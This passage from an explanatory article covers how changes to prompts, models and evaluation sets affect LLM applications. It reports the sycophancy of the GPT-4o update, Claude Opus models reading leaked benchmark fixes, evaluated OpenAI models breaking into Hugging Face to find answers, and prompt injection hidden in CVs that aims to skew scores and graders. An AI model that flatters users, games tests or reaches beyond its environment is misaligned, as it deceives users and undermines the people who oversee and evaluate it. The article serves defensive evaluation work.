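| Answering from supplied documents | 15 | From 93.3% to 80% |
| Following instructions | 15 | Up 13 percentage points |

Each of these changes amounts to a difference of two test cases. Commey then tested parts of the template separately. Telling the model to be a helpful assistant had no effect, so he attributed the losses to generic rules that conflicted with the task's rules.

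The extraction result reversed in a later version of the paper with 30 cases per task, which complicates this explanation. Llama 3 passed none of the cases with the basic prompt and 28 with the full generic one. The test accepted only responses that were entirely valid JSON, a standard data format, and with the basic prompt the models often added explanations or formatting marks.

Performance at answering from documents still depended heavily on the prompt. When Commey appended generic rules to the request, Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, fell from 26 passes to 9, while Llama 3 rose from 19 to 22. He also tried guidance that explicitly preserved the task's own rules, but both models did worse than with the basic prompt, Qwen with 21 passes and Llama 3 with 16. Conflict between rules is therefore not the whole explanation.

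Qwen's fall to 9 is too large to be explained by chance, but Llama 3's changes of three cases could be. Commey ran each case only once and wrote both the prompts and the tests. The document test checked for citations and expected words, but not whether every claim was supported. The study shows that an edit can help one task or model and hurt another, so a team can't assume an edit that worked elsewhere will work in its own product. Commey acknowledges that the study doesn't show that generic advice usually makes applications worse.

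### Which controls would have caught which failure

Teams usually start managing prompts with version control, which records who changed each line, when, and who approved it, and lets them restore an earlier version. The record also needs to include the model version, settings such as reasoning effort, and the code that assembles the context, because restoring the prompt's wording alone may not restore the earlier behavior.

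Neither company's problem came from a lack of review procedures alone. The table compares the main controls they adopted with the failures described above.

| Control | Company and date | What it could have caught | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public system prompts | xAI, May 2025 | The May edit, if the published text matches the live prompt | In July the bot received lines that weren't in the published prompt |
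| Compulsory review of prompt edits | xAI, May 2025 | The May edit | The July change came through code |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | xAI, May 2025 | Either Grok failure, once it had begun | Users noticed first in July |
| Simulations of the July threads | xAI, July 2025 | The old lines, if run after every code update | Other threads may cause different failures |
| Broad evaluations and ablations for each prompt edit | Anthropic, April 2026 | The length limit | The caching bug involved no prompt edit |
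| More employees using the public version | Anthropic, April 2026 | Possibly the caching bug | The display change hid the bug there too |
| Automated code review with access to more code | Anthropic, April 2026 | The caching bug | It depends on the reviewing model |
| Trial periods and gradual release | Anthropic, April 2026 | The lower effort setting and perhaps the length limit | Some users still get the worse version |

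xAI used its simulations to confirm the repair and has not said whether they now run before every release. It also announced extra "observability systems and pre-release processes" without describing them.

Anthropic tested its automated code review on the change that had introduced the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the necessary code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after that change, so a review at the time with the best publicly available model would probably have missed the bug.

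A filter on Grok's output could have stopped many of the July posts, whether a prompt line, the model or a user had caused them. Messing said he would have expected such a filter, and during the episode xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A filter would have been less useful in May, when many of the replies were calm and factual in tone but unrelated to the question.

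Automated tests could have caught the two bugs in the code more directly, without judging any answers. Grok's context contained 11 extra lines, and Claude Code's was missing reasoning it should have included. A test can assemble a context from stored inputs and compare it with an approved copy, much as pinning does for a tool's description. For Grok, the comparison would have shown the extra lines before the update went live. For Claude Code, the test would have had to simulate an hour's break, continue for several turns and check that the new reasoning was still there.

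## Model changes: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The changes to Grok and Claude Code affected the text and software around a model, but in April 2025 OpenAI changed the model itself by releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a failure that involved no attacker, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI calls the behavior sycophancy, a term it uses for more than flattery. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some of them relied on it for deeply personal advice.

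### A reward for pleasing the user

After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of good responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

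Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main reward counts, training favors the candid reply. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favors flattery. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward.

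OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it on its own, so the problem may have come from combining them, as can happen with lines in a prompt.

### Why the tests favored release

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update because it expected the difference to be fairly subtle. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

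Before the release, OpenAI had checked the new version in four ways:

- Offline evaluations, which are stored sets of test cases, covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.
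- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also tracked false output and deception, but mostly to follow progress rather than to block a release.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. None of that work had yet produced a test that a new version had to pass before release.

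The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used users' ratings to help judge the result. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and testing. The test was also poorly suited to detecting harm that appears slowly, since a person can enjoy a flattering answer and regret acting on it a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

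OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable numbers against a few testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to tell how strong a warning their unease was.

A threat model could have exposed the gap in testing without relying on anyone's intuition. For each new reward, the team could have asked what unwanted behavior would also earn it and which release test would catch that behavior. Flattery is an obvious way to earn a thumbs-up, and the team would have found no test for it.

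### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised broader changes:

- Problems with false output, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight, and some updates will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Offline evaluations and A/B tests will improve, including tests of whether a model follows OpenAI's published principles for its behavior.
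- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests address the problem that had just occurred. Letting qualitative evidence block a release could help catch problems nobody has thought to test for, but only if someone is willing to delay a release because of an impression. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was or whether the new tests would have detected it.

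### Pinned versions, moving aliases and forced retirements

OpenAI could undo its update because it still had the previous version. A company that builds on another company's model may not have that option, and may not know that the model has changed. Its software calls the model through an API, an interface for programs, and names a model in each request. Different names can come with quite different guarantees about whether the model will change.

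| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Notice of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | One fixed version until the supplier retires it | A retirement notice |
| Moving alias | Whichever version the name points to at the time | The release of the new version may be the only notice |
| Forced retirement | Failed requests after a set date | OpenAI: normally at least 6 months, or 3 months for specialized models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*: at least 60 days |

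A pinned version can be hard to tell from an alias. Google Cloud has offered Gemini aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version. As of October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release and recommended exact versions for production. Newer Claude names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, contain no date and look like aliases, but Anthropic says they are pinned. In Claude Code, though, short names such as "sonnet" can point to the latest version. Anthropic warns companies that run Claude Code through third-party cloud services to pin their versions, because a new release can otherwise make it "break silently" for some users.

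Pinning delays a change but doesn't prevent it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop working 60 days later, on January 22. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which leaves its API on December 11. It gave only three months' notice, from October 14 to January 14, for the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but OpenAI didn't give a reason.

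People who use ChatGPT directly may get much less notice before a model is withdrawn. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, while API customers could keep using it. OpenAI had already withdrawn the model once, around the release of GPT-5, and restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to switch.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but by November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had finished its tests in August had to decide whether to repeat them. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, eleven days before GPT-5, so some customers had to move their tests as well as their application.

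Settings may not carry over from one version to the next. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, which returns an error for requests that include the setting. A team that used temperature 0 to make its tests more repeatable needs another approach, such as running each test several times.

A customer who pins a model version also has to trust the supplier to run it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models, including 50 on defenses. They place a boundary between customer and supplier, across which the customer sends data and receives little more than claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. They found cryptographic and hardware defenses against a dishonest supplier, but none that a customer could adopt without the supplier's cooperation.

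Suppliers can also degrade a model by accident. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 worse without any change to the API. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. A customer can catch such faults by regularly running a small set of tests on the live service, even when no update is due.

### How a better model can create a threat

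Suppose the team behind the recruiting tool switches to a better model and leaves its code, prompt and data flow diagram unchanged. The old model usually asked the recruiter to confirm before it booked an interview, although nobody had told it to. The new model is better at finishing tasks and books the interview without asking, so the tool has lost a safeguard that the team didn't design and may not have noticed.

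Or suppose the old model couldn't read the small print in scanned CVs. Instructions that applicants hid there had no effect, so the team recorded scans as low risk. The new model can read the small print, so it could follow those instructions. But suppliers also train newer models to resist such instructions, so an upgrade could increase or reduce this risk.

These examples are invented, but a team can check a real application for the same problem by asking which safeguards depend solely on how the current model behaves. For the booking function, the team could stop relying on the model's behavior and add code that blocks any booking the recruiter hasn't approved. It should also record which model version each assumption describes. If the system prompt changes along with the model, as it did when Anthropic introduced a length limit with Opus 4.7, the team should test the two together.

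### Regressions behind a rising average

A team usually compares two versions by their average scores, which can hide a lot. Suppose it runs both on 1,000 test cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 670 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 250 |

The new version gets 720 cases right instead of 700, but it fails 30 that the old version got right. The team may reasonably accept these failures if they are scattered at random. But if they are all CVs from one country, the upgrade has introduced discrimination even though the score improved.

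Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of drift, the probability that two versions reach different outcomes on the same request:

```
D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]
```

Here x is a request of the kind the system receives, and g is the outcome, such as answering, declining, asking a person or authorizing an action. A team estimates D on a stored set of requests. If the outcome in the example is just "right" or "wrong", D is (50 + 30) / 1,000, or 8%, even though accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since 50 of those 80 changes were improvements. The team can use D to work out how many cases to inspect.

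D does not detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. A candid reply and a flattering reply both count as "answering", so D could have been zero for the GPT-4o update. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well, though a correctness score might also miss flattery. D also gives a harmless change the same weight as an unauthorized payment.

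Because of random variation, the same version can reach different outcomes on two runs, so a team should first compare the old version with itself. If that comparison gives 5%, 8% between versions is less alarming than it seems. Abbas and colleagues don't report measurements of D.

### Predicting which cases will regress

Hidden regressions can be much larger in real updates than in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates to small open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, math and programming.

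In one update, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. But Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Given the overall rise, Qwen3 must also have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had got wrong.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and the old one got only about 42% right. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems on which the old model did well, the updated model missed only 31 of the 1,196 problems the old one had answered correctly.

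Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could flag a regression when a request arrives. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler math. For harder math and code, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update.

Confidence was also less useful without knowledge of whether the old model would have been right, which a live system usually lacks. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, confidence ranked a regressed question as riskier than an unaffected one 82 to 85% of the time. Without information about the old model's correctness, the figure fell to between 59 and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

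As a trial, the researchers sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of their three examples showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a benchmark with 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes canceled out the benefit. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

Most companies that rent a model couldn't use this approach because many of the signals require access to the model's internal calculations. It also requires the old model to still be running, so it can't be used after the provider retires that model.

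The study measured accuracy, not safety. Newer versions usually had higher averages, but every update made some previously correct answers wrong.

### Testing each kind of risk separately

A team that can't predict individual regressions can at least catch a bad result in one area when the average is good. Chishti and colleagues propose that the team write a "production contract" with measurable requirements, group its tests by type of risk, and block an update if any group misses its threshold. For an assistant that writes code, the contract might require more than 95% of database functions to pass their tests, every JSON output to have the correct format, and no security violations.

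The researchers ran each of 25 prompts three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, through the web interface. Authentication and SQL functions stayed stable overall, but structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. Either change could break a program that expected the old format.

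Calling a model "safer" can be ambiguous. For a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested JSON, while three newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. The empty JSON may be the more cautious response, but an application that needs the data would still fail.

The trial is too small to show whether newer Claude models are safer. Running each of about eight prompts in a group five times would produce about 40 responses. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent runs. So a trial of this size couldn't have shown that a model met a requirement of "no security violations".

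Chishti and colleagues also report that an SQL function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that Anthropic made an unannounced change. Random variation could explain the difference just as well. Knowing the exact model version would have helped distinguish between the two explanations, but the web interface didn't show it.

### Whether newer models write safer code

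Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, provide much stronger evidence about one kind of risk. They tested 32 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, with three successive generations of each family. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages, for a total of 380,800 programs. The prompts didn't mention security. One test checked whether a program worked, and another attacked it with input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

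The answer depends on what one counts. These are approximate results for Google's largest models on a single attempt, partly calculated from the study's figures.

| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that work and are secure | 38% | 66% | Yes |
| Programs that work but are insecure | 31% | 28% | No significant change |
| Insecure share of the working programs | 44% | 30% | Yes |

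The newer model writes secure programs much more often, but a developer who asks it for one program is almost as likely as before to get one that works but is insecure. Such a program is especially risky because ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

In all seven families, the newest large model wrote more programs that worked and were secure than the first one did. The share of programs that worked but were insecure on a single attempt also fell significantly in every family except Google's, but no family reached zero. OpenAI's share fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of that drop had occurred by GPT-5.

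In an earlier study of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues disagree about the overall trend, and their case is stronger because they covered more model families. They also found no general disadvantage for open models.

Newer models sometimes did worse on individual weaknesses. In one task, models had to write a function that searches a user's text for a pattern the user also supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing sets of strings. This makes the function more flexible, but some regular expressions take an extremely long time to run on certain texts. An attacker who supplies both can tie up the server, which STRIDE classifies as denial of service.

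Other regressions affected particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro often allowed integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely. Almost every model failed to remove line breaks before writing a user's text to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

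The benchmark tested several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so these results may not apply to other programs. The tasks were also single functions, whereas coding agents work on whole projects. Because the benchmark is older than most of the models, some may have been trained on its tasks, which would make newer models look safer than they are.

Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models. They also found a safeguard that depends much less on the model, in a Python library for checking signed login tokens. The library won't decode a token unless the programmer specifies which signing method to accept, so nearly all the models specified one. In tasks that involved checking these tokens, 4% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with 73% of the Go ones.

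## Evaluation sets: how SWE-bench Verified stopped measuring what it was built to measure

A team that compares two versions of a model relies on its tests, which can also go wrong. From August 2024, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems, to report how well their models did software engineering. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the set, stopped reporting scores on it. Some of the tests rejected correct work, and the leading models had seen some of the answers during training, though no attacker had caused either problem.

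The scores also mattered for safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and the company's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A benchmark that rejects correct work can make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is.

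### How the benchmark graded a fix

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem starts from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change without seeing the tests.

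Two sets of tests grade the result. One set fails on the old code and passes after the real fix. The other passes before and after the real fix, so it catches a change that breaks something else. The model's change has to pass every test in both sets.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair because the issue was too vague, the tests were too specific, or the tests could fail because of the operating system. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, assigning three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

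### Tests that rejected correct fixes

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

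| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a detail the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 | For pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the issue |
| Tests too wide: they check work the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 | For sympy, a math library, the tests cover three issues and the description covers one |
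| Other | 5.1% | 7 | |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% | 82 | |

In the pylint problem, a model could write a correct fix and still fail the tests because it didn't name its function `get_annotation`.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model was failing. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty, since nobody audited the 362 problems outside that selection. The research group Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10% were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix. But maintainers who accept a fix are judging the code, not whether an outsider could guess a function's name from the issue. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

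A reviewer can find this fault by asking whether a competent engineer who had never seen the real fix could pass the tests. The 2024 reviewers asked roughly that question and still approved dozens of bad problems.

### Models that knew the answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve because their tests were faulty. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from text about the later release.

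All 12 projects are public, and many developers train models on public code. To see how far this had contaminated the set, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in it, over 15 turns each. For certain problems, all three models could reproduce the real fix or specific wording from the description. Given only the ID of one Django problem, Gemini wrote out the corrected pattern for checking usernames, including the line numbers of the change.

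GPT-5 had access to the answers while it questioned the models, so it might have given some away. OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for such leaks. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 80.9% score came from memorization.

The two faults also made each other worse. A test that requires an unguessable name fails a capable model that has never seen the fix and passes a weaker one that has memorized it. A rising score on the 82 faulty problems is therefore better evidence that models have seen the fixes than that they have become more skilled. If those problems were impossible to solve without having seen the fixes, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best reported result.

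### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's checks had found some leaked answers there too, but fewer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In July, less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

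For this audit, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each one, and a researcher then made the final judgment, counting 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 (34.1%). Some tasks had familiar faults, such as tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out something the tests required. Other descriptions were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two.

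The remaining fault was tests that accept an incomplete fix, which inflates scores. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Subtracting those tasks leaves 23 to 25% of the benchmark where a correct fix might fail. If models could pass none of those tasks legitimately, their scores couldn't legitimately exceed about 77%. The best score was 80.3%, so either some of the "broken" tasks are hard but solvable, or some models were getting answers without solving the tasks.

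In May, VentureBeat reported that an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by the company Datacurve had found each project's full edit history, including the real fix, in the test environment. Most models ignored it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each read the fix in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for faults. But Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June because of the same problem and replaced it with DeepSWE.

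That swap changed the ranking. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. A company that bought whichever of the two agents ranked higher could have chosen differently in July than in May only because the tests had changed.

DeepSWE avoids the known faults fairly well. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned. Hand-written programs check what the code does, regardless of how the model wrote it, and the agents have no internet access. The main weakness is the benchmark's small size. With 113 tasks, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way as an estimate of performance on similar tasks.

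Artificial Analysis has since dropped DeepSWE from its index as well. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says version 2.1 averages three other benchmarks: FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. OpenAI named no successor to SWE-Bench Pro and asked for new benchmarks, written for the purpose by experienced developers. SWE-bench Verified has had several replacements, and the first had the same problems within months.

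### Who can change the tests

Few companies can repair a public benchmark, but most can look after their own tests. Those tests belong in the threat model because they determine which versions reach users, and an edit to a test can let a bad version through. Natanzi and Tang include both evaluation data and training data among the things an attacker may be able to influence.

For the recruiting tool, a first inventory might look like this.

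| Part | Who can change it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Engineers, and applicants if the team takes cases from real CVs | Where each case came from and why anyone removed it |
| Expected answers | Whoever labels the cases, or recruiters if their past decisions serve as labels | Who decided, and whether they saw the tool's answer first |
| Grader | The team, and the supplier if a rented model does the grading | The grader's prompt and exact model version |
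| Pass mark | Often the manager who also wants the release | The old mark, the new one and the reason |
| Test environment | Engineers, and any agent under test that finds a way to | What the agent could read, write and reach over the network |

A July 2026 incident shows why the last row includes agents under test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that models OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for benchmark answers. A test environment therefore needs its own threat model.

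### How a changed test creates a threat

**Dropped hostile cases.** Test sets need updating as products change. During an update, an engineer may delete 240 old CVs containing hidden instructions because every version for a year has ignored those instructions, so the CVs no longer distinguish one version from another. The average score barely changes, but the team loses the cases meant to catch a future version that does follow such instructions. The team is then in the same position as OpenAI, which had no sycophancy test to stop its GPT-4o update.

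Outsiders can corrupt a test set if its cases come from logs they can write to. Real CVs make realistic tests, so the team might add last month's applications and treat the tool's scores as correct where recruiters accepted them. Suppose some of those CVs contained a hidden line that raised the score, and the recruiters didn't notice. The expected score for a mediocre applicant could then be 9, and a new model that ignores the hidden line and gives a 5 would fail the case, while a model that obeys it would pass. An applicant could cause this without knowing that the test set exists. Somebody should therefore label cases from logs without seeing the tool's answer, and the team should limit how many can come from any one source.

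A more lenient grader can raise a tool's score even if the tool hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of the tool's answers are right. The old grader passes 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, for a score of 77%. A new grader also passes 95% of the right answers but passes 30% of the wrong ones, for a score of 82%. If the pass mark is 80%, the tool fails under the old grader and passes under the new one.

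An applicant can also target a grader that is a language model. If the applicant hides the line "this assessment is accurate" in a CV and the tool's summary repeats it, the line becomes part of the grader's input and may skew both the summary and the grade.

Human graders can be unreliable too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British medical exam in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study, 28 people who graded programming work with a shared rubric showed almost no agreement with each other, and they were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. The team can keep a few hundred old answers with agreed verdicts and have each new grader, human or automated, mark them first. It's worth keeping a separate count of the wrong answers that the grader passes.

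**Prompts tuned on the test cases.** Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 200 cases and keeps the best. If every version has a true pass rate of 90% and their chance errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 94%. In practice, luck adds less than that because versions of one prompt usually fail many of the same cases. But an engineer who reads the failures and adds a line to the prompt for each one is fitting the prompt directly to those cases.

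The remedy is a second set of cases that nobody tunes on. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) did this for a benchmark and found that models' scores on the held-out tasks differed from their public scores by 2.7 points on average, and that the models ranked in almost the same order. If a team's scores dropped by much more than that on its held-out cases, it would suggest that the prompt had been fitted to the cases used for tuning.

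A company's private tests can leak without appearing on the web. Someone may paste test cases into the prompt as examples, or store the expected answers in a folder that the AI system searches. A coding agent may also find the answers in the project's version history, as it could in SWE-Bench Pro. To check for leaks, the team can change the names, dates and figures in its test cases and see whether the score falls.

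Lowering the pass mark takes the least effort, since it means editing one number, and the reason may sound sensible the day before a release. Changing the pass rule can have the same effect. If only the average has to pass, where previously each group of tests did, good summaries can offset cases where the system obeyed an injection. Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties and approval workflows against insiders with privileged access. Here, that would mean the person who wants the release can't lower the mark.

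When the tests have to change, the team can run the old version of the tool on the new tests before using them to judge the new version. If the old version's score jumps from 77% to 82%, the tests got easier. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, took a similar precaution in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to validate its own setup. Epoch AI tells readers that it runs only 484 of the 500 Verified problems and that it substantially upgraded the software around the models in February 2026. Without that notice, a reader might mistake a jump in scores that month for progress.

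### How many cases a claim needs

Teams often set a pass mark of zero for the worst failures, such as obeying a hidden instruction. What zero failures can establish depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3
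p ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small
```

If the tool has no failures on 300 hostile CVs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After the engineer's tidying, only 60 CVs are left. The tool still has zero failures and meets the pass mark, but the true rate could now be as high as 5%. The results page would show this difference only if the team printed the number of CVs next to the zero.

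The limit assumes independent cases and covers only attacks like the ones tested, as with the 720 injection attempts against Claude Code. Testing 300 rewordings of one trick therefore provides little evidence about any other trick.

Comparing two versions takes far more cases than most people expect. Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 87% and the team tests each version on its own random sample. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Those choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

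```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² * (0.90*0.10 + 0.87*0.13) / (0.90 - 0.87)²
  = 7.84 * 0.2031 / 0.0009
  ≈ 1,770 cases for each version
```

So the team needs roughly 1,800 cases per version. With 200, it would detect the fall only about 15% of the time, though that would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. A drop of 3% is easy to miss in a small test set, and Anthropic's initial tests of its length limit missed one of that size.

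Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number, because cases that both versions pass or both fail cancel out. What counts then is the drift measure D, with pass and fail as the two outcomes. For the same fall of 3 points, the number of cases is approximately:

```
n ≈ 7.84 * D / 0.0009
```

| Share of cases with a different verdict (D) | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 |
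| 8% | about 700 |
| 20.4% | about 1,780 |

The last row shows what to expect if the two versions fail independently, in which case the saving disappears. Two versions of one product usually fail many of the same cases, so D tends to be smaller.

Random variation between runs adds to D. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repeats, although the models' overall scores hardly changed between repeats. A team that sees one case switch from pass to fail should run it again before looking for a cause. Averaging several runs of every case removes much of this noise but doesn't make up for having too few different cases.

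### Right once and right every time

Averages over many runs are good for comparing versions, but they don't show how consistent a tool is, which matters when it handles each applicant only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between answering correctly on a single try and answering correctly every time.

Their benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four closely related versions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. A seed question had to be easy to explain and solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

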